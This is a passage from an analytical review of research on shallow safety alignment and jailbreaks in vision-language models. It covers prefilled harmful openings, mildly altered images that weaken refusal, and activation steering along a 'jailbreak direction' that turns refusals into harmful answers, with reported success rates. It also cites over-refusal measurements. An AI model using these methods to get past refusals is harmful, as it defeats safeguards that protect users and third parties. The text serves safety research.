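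Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the effect of such an opening on its own. The base version of the model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models had already learned this from pre-training. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making these opening words more likely.

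To see whether it takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL = Σ P_aligned(v) × ln[P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum is over every possible next token v. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, the safety-trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 1.76. If the models nearly agree later in the answer, with the safety-trained model giving the two tokens 0.5 and 0.5 and the base model giving them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is only 0.02.

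In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat and base models was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so the chat model does little to stop a harmful answer once it is past the opening. When the models were given the beginning of a harmful answer to continue, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50% as that beginning got longer. The divergence doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because chat models also differ from base models in the rest of their later training, including ordinary instruction tuning.

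Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers for training don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse to continue. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to learn from. This is also a gap in coverage, but the missing cases are unfinished harmful answers, not unfamiliar requests. Adding examples that recover from a harmful start often made the model more robust to several common attacks.

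*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, based on gradients. It argues that early tokens get a stronger training signal than later ones because they depend on a shorter context and influence everything after them, so safety training leaves later tokens partly unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on.

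Qi and colleagues would also predict that decline, so it can't distinguish between the explanations. Late tokens in a refusal may also have weak gradients, and so change the model little, simply because the model can already predict them, regardless of their position. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss −ln p with respect to that token's score has a size of 1 − p. A refusal's first word might have a probability of 0.05 under the base model, which gives a gradient of 0.95. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the next word might have a probability of 0.9, which gives a gradient of only 0.1.

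Bach and colleagues give good evidence that the later tokens matter. They adjusted the model's probabilities during generation to suppress tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did. The success rate of attacks that supply the start of an answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability.

A model whose safety behaviour is shallow can still recognise harm well. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful content became easier to distinguish in a model's internal state further into an answer, provided that researchers read that state at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model may therefore detect harm better as it writes but still continue the answer.

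The pattern also depends on how a language model is trained. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow, but its method trains a model to assess a request before answering. The resulting divergence spreads over the assessment and peaks near the token that records the decision.

All of this evidence comes from text, and it doesn't explain why adding an image would make a refusal less likely. But it suggests why the effect could be so damaging. If an image makes the opening words of a refusal slightly less likely, the model has little training to stop it later in the answer.

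### Two distances for a harmful image

*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the argument to images. "OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. The paper proposes that a harmful input can stay close enough to the pre-training data for the model to understand it, but move far enough from the safety data that the model no longer refuses.

To state this exactly, they turn each input x into a vector φ(x) using the model's pre-trained feature extractor. The distance from x to a dataset D is the smallest cosine distance to any example z in it:

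dist(x, D) = min over z in D of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(z))]

The cosine depends on the angle between two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If x is the original harmful input and x′ an altered version, Zhou and colleagues require that

dist(x′, D_pre) ≤ dist(x, D_pre) + δ₁

dist(x′, D_align) ≥ dist(x, D_align) + δ₂

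with δ₂ > δ₁ ≥ 0. The alteration may take the input only slightly further from the pre-training data, but it must take it substantially further from the safety data.

This invented example is in two dimensions, so an angle is enough to describe each vector's direction. The pre-training data contain examples at 0°, 30° and 60°, and the safety data contain one example at 0°. We start with a harmful photograph at 10° and set δ₁ to 0.05 and δ₂ to 0.2.

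| Input | Angle | Distance to pre-training data | Distance to safety data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original photograph | 10° | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Altered photograph | 50° | 0.015 | 0.357 |
| Heavily altered photograph | 120° | 0.500 | 1.500 |

The altered photograph meets both conditions. It is still 10° from the nearest pre-training example, but it is now 50° from the only safety example. The heavily altered photograph is even further from the safety data, but it fails the first condition, and the model may no longer understand it.

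We still can't tell from these distances whether the model refuses. Suppose one model refuses anything within 20° of a safety example, and another anything within 60°. Both refuse the original photograph, but only the second refuses the altered one at 50°. The data and the distances are the same for both models, so the difference must come from how far refusal generalises. The two-distance argument therefore needs the same extra premise as the coverage lemma.

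The measure also has weaknesses. Adding examples to a dataset can never increase an input's distance to the nearest example. If the safety data were a subset of the pre-training data, as in the coverage lemma, every input would therefore be at least as close to the pre-training data as to the safety data, including inputs that the model always refuses. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each altered input with its original. But a dataset with billions of examples will still tend to contain something close to any mildly altered input, so the first condition is easy to meet.

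The choice of features also matters. A pre-trained extractor represents the similarities that were useful in pre-training, but refusal may depend on details that barely affect the angle between two feature vectors. For example, the angle between photographs of a rifle in a museum and a rifle on a workbench might be small, although the second photograph may be a much stronger reason to refuse.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure the distances on real safety data. They used the two conditions to describe what an effective alteration should do, and tested the idea through the models' behaviour and internal states. Outsiders don't have the data needed to measure the distances for the commercial models in their experiments. With an open model, researchers could test the premise much more directly by training on a known safety set, calculating both distances for many harmful images, and checking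 whether, among images the model understands equally well, refusals become less frequent as distance from the safety data increases.

### From an inevitable conflict to one possible explanation

Zhou and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper, from November 2025, that the inconsistency between pre-training and safety training is inevitable. A 2026 revision is more cautious. It calls the difference in robustness an "evidence-consistent interpretation rather than a demonstrated causal mechanism", and states that their formal account and measurements require only that refusal be less robust than recognition of harmful intent, whatever the reason.

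The revision is right to separate gaps in the safety data from gaps in the model's behaviour. Some gap in the data may well be inevitable, because no safety dataset can include every image a model could understand. But the argument for inevitability requires a gap in behaviour, and the size of that gap depends on how well refusal generalises, which developers may be able to improve.

The revised paper names two other possible causes. One is that safety may require finer distinctions than understanding does. A model can describe a rifle correctly without working out whether the user wants to identify it, clean it or build one, but it needs that information to decide whether to refuse. A small change to an image could alter the decision without changing the description, even if safety training had been as large and varied as pre-training. Broader safety training alone might not help much, and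 developers would need closely matched harmful and harmless examples to teach the distinction.

The other possibility is that the safety data covers too few forms of input. This is close to the original explanation but much less pessimistic, since developers can reduce a shortage of examples. In a small trial in the same paper, fine-tuning on harmful requests in an altered visual form restored most refusals for that form. This is evidence against the conflict being unavoidable, at least for the forms of input that developers think to include.

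## Why can a slightly altered image weaken refusal while the model still understands it?

Slightly altering a harmful image can make a vision-language model more likely to give a harmful answer, but altering it heavily makes a harmful answer less likely again. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern "weak-OOD" because the effect is greatest when the input is only slightly out of distribution. Their two-distance argument would explain the initial increase in harmful answers, because a mild alteration could weaken refusal without preventing understanding. They think a heavy alteration stops the model from understanding the request, so it can no longer give the answer the user wanted.

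### Harmful answers rise, then fall

Zhou and colleagues altered harmful inputs in three ways, each at several strengths, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were unsafe. Only one of the three tests, which rearranged parts of the picture, included an unaltered version for comparison. This table gives the share of unsafe answers to 200 inputs from MM-SafetyBench:

| Model | Unaltered | Mildly altered | Most heavily altered |
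| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 60.5% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5% | 64.0% | 42.5% |
| Doubao-1.6 | 57.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |

The rise for GPT-4o is 26 more unsafe answers out of 200. For Doubao-1.6, a ByteDance model, it is only nine, which could easily be chance. The later falls, of 18.5 to 22.5 points, are less likely to be. With the other two kinds of alteration, the rate of unsafe answers also peaked at an intermediate strength in all three models. One of these blends in a second picture, which leaves little of the harmful one at high strength, so a fall there is unsurprising.

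In a further test on GPT-4.1, adding random noise, compressing the image and shifting it sideways all turned some refusals into answers, while rotating it had less effect. But models often respond differently when given the same input twice, so some refusals would have become answers even if the image had not been altered. Some answers would also have become refusals, but these changes were not counted.

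A mild alteration can make a picture much harder for a model to interpret. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that a light blur resembling frosted glass lowered models' scores on a general vision test by 8.1 points, more than most other corruptions did at high severity. Sometimes the light version of this blur lowered scores more than the heavy one. The strength at which harmful answers peak for one kind of alteration is therefore a poor guide to where they peak for another.

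### Separating understanding from refusal

Zhou and colleagues split the probability of a harmful answer into three parts. At a given strength of alteration, let C be the event that the model still understands the harmful intent, R the event that it refuses, and H the event that it gives the harmful answer requested. H requires both that C happens and that R doesn't, so the chain rule of probability gives

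P(H) = P(C) × P(not R | C) × P(H | C, not R)

If we write A for P(H), I for P(C), r for P(R | C) and q for the last factor, this becomes

A = I(1 − r)q

Understanding and refusal need not be independent in this formula, because r is the chance that the model refuses an input it has understood. The formula includes q because a model can understand a request, not refuse it, and still give an answer too vague or incomplete to be harmful.

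Here is an invented example:

| Alteration | I | r | q | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Mild | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Mild alteration raises the chance that the model does not refuse from 0.15 to 0.40, a factor of 2.7, and barely changes I and q, so A more than doubles. Strong alteration lowers refusal further, but I and q fall so much that A falls back almost to its value for the unaltered image.

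To find the peak, we take the logarithm of A and differentiate with respect to the strength of alteration:

A′/A = I′/I − r′/(1 − r) + q′/q

At a peak between the two extremes, A′ is zero, so

−r′/(1 − r) = −I′/I − q′/q

The left side is the proportional gain in non-refusals, and the right side is the combined proportional loss in understanding and in the ability to answer. If a small increase in strength raises non-refusals by 5% but lowers I by 2% and q by 1%, A still rises by about 2%. A stops rising once the two losses add up to 5%.

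We should therefore expect a peak in a model that refuses 85% of the requests it understands, because weakening refusal can raise A a lot. If a model refuses only 5%, removing every refusal would raise A by about 5% at most, and even a small loss of understanding could cancel that gain.

The formula follows from the definitions, so it would hold whatever caused harmful answers to rise and fall. To support their explanation, Zhou and colleagues have to measure refusal and understanding separately and show that refusal weakens first.

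### The peak appears in a model that refuses

Zhou and colleagues compared four versions of LLaVA-1.5 on 168 inputs. One version with added safety training gave no harmful answers to the unaltered inputs. Mildly altering the images weakened its refusals, and its harmful answers peaked before the strongest alteration. The standard versions already answered many unaltered requests, and altering the images mostly reduced their harmful answers.

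This fits the prediction that harmful answers can peak only if the model initially refuses some requests. The evidence is limited, though, because only one version showed a clear peak, and the number of harmful answers can only rise if a model starts with none.

If a model hardly ever refuses, 1 − r is close to 1 and A is roughly I × q, so any fall in harmful answers comes almost entirely from poorer understanding or poorer answers. The decline in the standard versions therefore suggests that altering the image does worsen understanding or answers, and that weaker refusals initially outweigh this effect in the safety-trained version. Testing more models that rarely refuse would help measure how quickly I × q falls, without using a model to judge harm.

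Zhou and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer is harmful from a judge's scores for harm awareness and intent. It ranked a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 96.1% of the time, or 98.3% with a refusal score added. But the judge derived these scores from the same responses whose harmfulness the formula predicts, and an answer that follows the request without refusing is likely to be harmful almost by definition. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the cause, and Zhou and colleagues also describe this analysis as predictive, not causal.

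### Probes on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5

The most direct test uses three probes on MM-SafetyBench inputs. In the first, the model extracts key phrases from the image alone, and BERT, a language model, measures their similarity to the test set's own key phrases. The second and third probes pair the image with the original harmful question in text. In the second, the model labels the input harmful or harmless, and the third measures how often the model refuses to answer the question.

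| Model and alteration | Key-phrase similarity | Labelled harmful | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 0.2425 | 38.80% | 84.11% |
| GPT-4o-mini, mild | 0.2433 | 37.64% | 73.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, strongest | 0.2152 | 34.02% | 63.08% |
| GPT-5, none | 0.1889 | 5.61% | 97.74% |
| GPT-5, mild | 0.2387 | 21.64% | 91.10% |
| GPT-5, strongest | 0.1928 | 15.54% | 85.23% |

When the image is mildly altered, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate falls by 10.6 percentage points, but its harm-judgement accuracy (the share of inputs it labels harmful) falls by only 1.2 points. GPT-5's refusal rate falls by 6.6 points, raising its non-refusals from 2.26% to 8.90%. The typed question stays the same, so vaguer wording can't explain either model's drop.

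However, the typed question already reveals the harm, as in the tests with visual leakage, so the labels are weak evidence that the model can still read the image. Only the key-phrase probe tests this. GPT-4o-mini's similarity score hardly changes under mild alteration, which is some evidence that it can, but scores around 0.24 are hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated picture would score.

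The probes also explain the rise in harmful answers better than the later fall. For GPT-4o-mini, the strongest alteration lowers key-phrase similarity by 11% and harm-judgement accuracy by 12%, but multiplies non-refusals by 2.3. If we use either measure for I and the overall refusal rate for r, I(1 − r) is about twice its original value and still hasn't peaked. The later fall must therefore occur because q drops sharply or because the model has lost more understanding than the probes show. The probes don't measure q, and the closed models with a measured peak were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao-1.6, not GPT-4o-mini.

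GPT-5's answers do seem to be most harmful with mild alteration. Their average score on a harm scale from 1 to 5 rises from 1.45 to 2.24, then falls to 1.73 with the strongest alteration. But these scores don't fit the refusal rates if every refusal scores 1. A refusal rate of 91.10% would then limit the average to 1.36, even if all the other answers scored 5. Either the harm scores come from a different set of answers, or the judge gave many refusals a score above 1.

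### Models refuse more than they call harmful

Both models refuse many inputs that they don't label harmful, at least 45% of all inputs for GPT-4o-mini and 92% for GPT-5. If a harm judgement triggered refusal, the rates of refusal and harmful labels should be much closer.

The test set accounts for part of this gap. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) divides its 1,680 questions into 13 scenarios. Five of these, with 708 questions, concern political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial or health advice. The paper includes the advice questions because a model might lack the expertise to answer them safely. Their key phrases are typically not harmful, so a model that labels an investment question "harmless" may well be right. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) uses only eight of the 13 scenarios because even text-only models did poorly on the rest.

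These five scenarios make up 42% of the questions, so a model could reasonably have labelled only the other 58% harmful. GPT-4o-mini labelled just 38.80% harmful, so it missed at least a third of the plainly harmful questions. GPT-5 missed at least 90% of them.

The refusal rates are also odd. Even if GPT-5 refused every plainly harmful question, it would also have had to refuse about 95% of the political and advice questions to reach its overall rate of 97.74%. The corresponding share for GPT-4o-mini is 62%. Perhaps the refusal count includes replies that decline to give professional advice. If so, part of the fall after the images were altered may have little to do with dangerous requests. Separate results for the eight plainly harmful scenarios would settle this.

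A model can also refuse a request without judging it harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found text-only models that refused some harmless instructions even though their internal states grouped those instructions with other harmless ones. So the gap doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini misunderstood the requests. But a stable harm-judgement score can't show that whatever triggers most of its refusals survived the alteration. The score is stronger evidence that the model still understands the question than that it still recognises the danger.

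### Why would GPT-5 recognise more harm after alteration?

Under mild alteration, GPT-5's harm-judgement accuracy rises from 5.61% to 21.64% and its key-phrase similarity by about a quarter. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding stays intact or improves. But it's hard to see why rearranging a picture would make the model nearly four times as accurate at recognising harm, especially when the harmful question is still in the text.

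A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 refused to do the probes. If it declined to label many of the unaltered inputs, and the scoring counted those replies as errors, then fewer refusals on the altered inputs would raise its accuracy even if its understanding stayed the same. A refusal to describe an image also contains no useful key phrases. Checking the raw replies would show whether this happened.

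If it did, the probes don't measure understanding separately from refusal. GPT-4o-mini's results might then only appear stable, because fewer refusals could raise its accuracy and hide a loss of understanding. GPT-5's lower refusal rate would still be evidence that alteration weakens refusal, but its harm-judgement results would neither support nor contradict the claim that the model still understands the image.

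### What do the internal scores measure?

Outsiders can't read the internal states of GPT-5, so Zhou and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. They selected 100 harmful inputs that it refused, altered each one ten times, and calculated two scores from the model's internal states. For an original input x and its altered version x′, the intent score is

(1/L) Σ cos(h(x), h(x′))

where L is the number of layers, h is the model's state at the last token of the whole input, and the sum runs over the layers. The refusal score takes the state at the last token of the user's instruction, converts it into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, and measures its similarity to 50 words associated with refusal.

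When images were mildly altered, the intent score stayed high, but the refusal score dropped sharply in the middle and later layers. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model still understood the images but its refusal weakened.

The intent score measures general similarity, since nothing in its formula refers to harm. Two slightly different photographs of a cake, paired with the same question, would probably score highly too. A small change in overall similarity could also accompany a large change in the part of the state that represents danger. It would help to know how far the score falls when a harmless picture replaces the harmful one. If it stayed high, the score couldn't show whether the model still recognised the harm.

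Zhou and colleagues also took the scores at the wrong positions in the input. They cite Zhao and colleagues for their choice of tokens, but swap the two positions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, harmful instructions that a model accepted still resembled other harmful instructions at the last token of the instruction. At the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled accepted harmless instructions. The earlier position therefore seems to represent harm, and the later one refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the positions in this order and reports the same structure in five families of language models.

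If this order also holds in Qwen2.5-VL, the intent score was measured where the model represents refusal, and the refusal score where it represents harm. The results could then mean that altering the image weakened the model's recognition of harm, which is nearly the opposite of the original interpretation. They don't establish this, because the refusal score uses words associated with refusal, and the evidence about positions comes from text-only models. As they stand, the two scores can't show whether the model's recognition of harm or its refusal failed first.

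Choosing only inputs that the model refused creates another bias. Some of those inputs were probably close to the point where the model would answer, and almost any change would lead it to answer a few of them. Since the model had refused every input at the start, the refusal rate could only fall. Zhou and colleagues could check for this by applying the same alterations to inputs that the model originally answered and counting how many it then refused.

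### Does understanding survive in other experiments?

Work on ordinary visual tasks supports part of the explanation. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the vectors that LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector passes to the backbone and found only minor drops in accuracy on several visual tests. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) also found that the order of these vectors largely doesn't affect models' performance. A model may therefore still identify a weapon when the parts of the picture are in the wrong order. However, these experiments shuffled the vectors after the encoder had processed an intact picture, whereas Zhou and colleagues rearranged the picture beforehand, which can also cut objects into pieces.

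How much a model still understands of an altered image also depends on the task. *Feather the Throttle* (2024) scrambled the position information attached to the image's vectors. This made a model drastically worse at locating objects and substantially worse at reading text, but had relatively little effect on other tests. So a model might recognise a weapon in a rearranged photograph but fail to read a harmful request in a rearranged image of text.

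Results for other alterations are mixed. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models handle many common corruptions fairly well, presumably because these often appear in the training data. But *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) converted a model's image vectors into words and found that simple visual changes altered those words significantly. Broad pre-training may make understanding robust to many alterations, but clearly not all.

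Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, measured both safety and general ability under random noise. They tested general ability with MM-Vet, a set of varied visual tasks, and safety by how often models produced toxic text.

| Model | MM-Vet score, clean | MM-Vet score, noisy | Toxic outputs, clean | Toxic outputs, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 57.2% |
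| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.0% | 31.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7% | 24.0% | 34.8% | 44.1% |

In all three models, the share of non-toxic outputs fell by 6% to 14% of its original value, and the MM-Vet score by 5% to 10%. Safety may have suffered slightly more, but the results don't clearly show refusal weakening while understanding stays intact. The comparison is also imperfect, because toxic text differs from a harmful answer to a request, and a model can lose some of the fine detail that MM-Vet tests and still understand what a picture shows.

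### Altered images do not always weaken refusal

An alteration can also make a model refuse more. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of over-refusal, found that most of its changes to images and text raised refusal rates by 5 to 12 percentage points. Adding a noisy background raised GPT-4.1's rate from 70% to 82%, although the GPT-5 and Gemini families changed by less than 5 points on average. Since alterations can also stop models from refusing harmful requests, the overall pattern resembles the CSR-Bench results, in which images made most models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

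Adding an unaltered image can also lower refusal in one model and raise it in another. According to *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of a set of harmful requests when they were given as text and 76.9% when they came with a harmful image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% as text and between 88% and 99% with an image, depending on the kind of image. Five of the ten models in the study refused more than 90% of the requests whatever the image.

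*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether adding a blank image to harmful and harmless requests makes a model more or less cautious. It used signal detection theory to separate how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of request from its refusal threshold, which is how dangerous a request must appear before the model refuses. The blank image clearly changed the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings. Ten became stricter and seven looser, so a blank image doesn't generally increase jailbreaks, although it did in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

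The same paper has stronger evidence than the weak-OOD probes provide that refusal can change while a model's reading of a request stays the same. When the blank image came after the request, the model's internal states at the request's tokens were unchanged, but its tendency to refuse still shifted. A failure to read the words therefore can't explain the shift, though the model could have reinterpreted the request at later tokens.

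## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and fail to refuse?

Safely handling a harmful request that involves an image takes three steps. If a user sends a photograph of a weapon and asks "How do I make this?", the model must recognise what the photograph shows, judge that helping would be dangerous, and then refuse. A failure at any step can lead to the same harmful answer, so the attack success rate doesn't show which step failed.

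Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that adding an image leads the model to judge harmful inputs as safe. Wei and colleagues call this view "safety perception failure" and propose instead that the model detects the harm, but that this doesn't trigger a refusal. Developers would need to improve the model's judgement of images if the first view is right, and to connect its existing judgement to refusal if the second is.

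### Evidence that images make harm look safe

Zou and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, using 160 implicitly harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. To make text-only versions, they had the model under test describe each image, then replaced the image with the description.

At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's internal state at the last input token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on text correctly classified inputs as harmful or harmless about 90% of the time. Probes trained and tested on images were correct only about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The test set had only 64 requests, each in three versions, so these figures are rough, but a 25-point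 gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

When Zou and colleagues trained a probe on text and tested it on images, it erred mostly towards "safe", giving that label to about 95% of the harmless inputs but also to about 70% of the harmful ones. Similarly, in a plot of the states at layer 15, harmful and harmless text form separate groups, while harmful and harmless image inputs overlap and lie mostly on the "safe" side of the boundary.

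They then compared two directions in the model's internal space:

s = mean state for harmless text − mean state for harmful text

m = mean state with images − mean state for the text versions

The cosine between m and s measures how far adding an image moves the state towards "safe". It was above 0.7 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Even a blank image moved the state somewhat towards "safe".

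The text versions used the models' own descriptions of the images, and the probes could usually detect the harm in those descriptions. The models had therefore seen enough to put the harmful content into words, at least when asked to describe the picture. If Zou and colleagues are right, the models fail at judging the content, and improving their visual perception alone wouldn't fix that.

### Evidence that the model recognises harm but does not refuse

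Wei and colleagues kept the typed request explicitly harmful. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B on 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. They also recorded the last token's hidden state at each layer, but split the harmful inputs into those the model refused and those it answered, which they call jailbroken.

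Harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs produced distinct internal states. If images made harm look safe, the jailbroken inputs should have resembled the harmless ones. At layer 19 of LLaVA, the direction in which the states varied most separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the direction with the next most variation separated refused inputs from jailbroken ones. Linear probes sorted inputs into the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers.

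This separation is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems. The harmless inputs were everyday pictures with ordinary questions, while many of the harmful ones had computer-generated pictures or keywords printed as images. A probe could tell these apart without detecting harm. Zou and colleagues also drew their harmless and harmful inputs from different sources, but that should have helped their probes, so the 65% is more surprising.

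The refused and jailbroken groups may also differ in topic. Wei and colleagues used all 13 scenarios in MM-SafetyBench, so about 29% of their harmful inputs concerned politics or professional advice. A model may well refuse these less often than requests about violence, and a probe could then predict refusal from the topic.

Wei and colleagues' other evidence is that many harmful answers contained safety warnings. For example, one set of hacking instructions ended with a reminder that hacking is illegal. They found the warnings with a list of phrases that includes "illegal" and "unethical", but also "please note that" and "it is important to note", which could easily appear in harmless answers such as recipes. Counting the same phrases in answers to harmless questions would show how well they indicate that the model recognised harm. In the hacking example, the warning also comes after the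 instructions, so the model may have recognised the harm only while writing the answer, too late to refuse at the start.

### Turning refusals into harmful answers

The strongest evidence from Wei and colleagues comes from changing the model's internal states. They first defined a jailbreak direction d, which points from the average refused input to the average jailbroken one:

d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

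Here μ_jail and μ_ref are the average states of the two groups, and dividing by the length makes d one unit long. They then measured how far an image moves a given input along this direction:

shift = [h(image and text) − h(text alone)] · d

In the middle and deep layers, this shift was larger for jailbroken inputs than for refused ones, and close to zero for harmless ones. This pattern follows partly from how d is defined, but it also held on data not used to estimate d. Directions estimated from three datasets and three kinds of image all had cosine similarities above 0.7.

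To test whether the direction d affects refusal, they took harmful inputs that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and added a vector along d to the model's internal states, scaled to the average shift in successful jailbreaks. They left the image, the text and the model's weights unchanged. As a control, they added vectors of the same length in a random direction. The table shows how many refusals became harmful answers.

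| Strength, relative to the average jailbreak shift | Jailbreak direction | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67.7% | 0.9% |
| 1.0 | 79.9% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 80.1% | 1.3% |

Removing the shift from HADES inputs had the opposite effect, cutting the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large random component left it at 84.2%. Because the inputs stayed the same, differences in topic or picture style can't explain these results. At least in LLaVA, movement along d controls whether the model refuses.

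Moving the state along d might have made the model classify the requests as less harmful, which would explain why it answered them. Asking the altered model whether each request was harmful would help to settle whether it still recognised the harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal in text-only models

Zhao and colleagues ran a test of that kind on text-only models. They estimated a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole input. Adding either direction to a harmless instruction could make a model refuse it. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

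To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, the model usually answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction makes a model refuse without changing its judgement of harm.

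A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" isn't a true refusal, because the model still answers the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallower level, by making the model produce refusal words. But "No" is such a word, so the direction might produce it whatever the model judges. Adding the direction to a harmful instruction also produced "No", although the correct answer was "Certainly". The test still shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the model's judgement stays the same.

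In their study, some but not all jailbreak prompts greatly weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Wei and colleagues propose the same pattern for images.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more between kinds of harm than refusal directions did. When Wei and colleagues estimated a jailbreak direction from one kind of harm in HADES, such as cruelty to animals, removing it worked almost as well on the other four. The jailbreak direction therefore behaves more like a refusal direction than a harmfulness direction, which favours their account of explicitly harmful inputs.

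### What can a linear probe show?

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read some information from the model's state, but not that the model uses it. For instance, a probe might detect that a picture contains printed words even if this has no effect on whether the model refuses. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing it and checking whether the answer changes.

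A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Zou and colleagues trained theirs on 768 states, each a list of 4,096 numbers for LLaVA. With so few examples for that many numbers, a probe can easily fit accidental patterns and miss a real one. Information about harm may also be available at another token. Both groups read the last token of the whole input, where Zhao and colleagues found that states group more by whether the model refuses than by whether the request is harmful. So the 65% result might mean only that the model was about to answer most of the harmful image requests.

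The cosine with the "safe" direction has the same problem. In this invented example, a state has just two coordinates, one for harm and one for refusal:

| Input | Harm | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless text, answered | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful text, refused | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful request with an image, answered | 1 | 0 |

The "safe" direction s goes from harmful text to harmless text, so it is (−1, −1). Adding the image changes the state from (1, 1) to (1, 0), so m is (0, −1). The cosine between s and m is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The image seems to have moved the input strongly towards "safe", but the harm coordinate hasn't changed. The similarity to the measured 0.7 is a coincidence, but the example shows that a high cosine is consistent both with the model missing the harm and with it seeing the harm and failing to refuse.

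This doesn't explain away one result from Zou and colleagues. They asked the models directly whether each request was harmful, and removing the "safe" component of the shift raised accuracy on image inputs to the text-only level. Whatever they removed had affected the models' stated judgements as well as their refusals.

### Explicit and implicit inputs test different things

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test data. As with visual leakage, a model can recognise explicitly harmful requests from the text alone, so these inputs can't show whether it would recognise a weapon in a photograph. With implicitly harmful inputs, the model has to work out the danger from the picture, and it may fail to do so. Both hypotheses could therefore be right about the inputs they were tested on.

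Wei and colleagues' account also fits implicitly harmful inputs less naturally. They describe an image as moving a request from a refused state to a jailbroken one, but without the image, the model would not have refused a harmless question such as "How do I make this?" Their jailbreak direction still distinguished refused from jailbroken implicit inputs quite well. This suggests that the model ends up in a similar state whether the harm is explicit or implicit, though it may reach that state in a different way.

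In LLaVA, removing the shift eliminated 85% of successful attacks on explicit HADES inputs but only 47% on implicit ones, as we would expect if the model had often missed the harm in the picture. In InternVL-Chat-19B, however, it eliminated about 95% of the implicit attacks. The balance between missing the harm and seeing it but failing to refuse may therefore vary between models.

### Recognising an unsafe image without judging it unsafe

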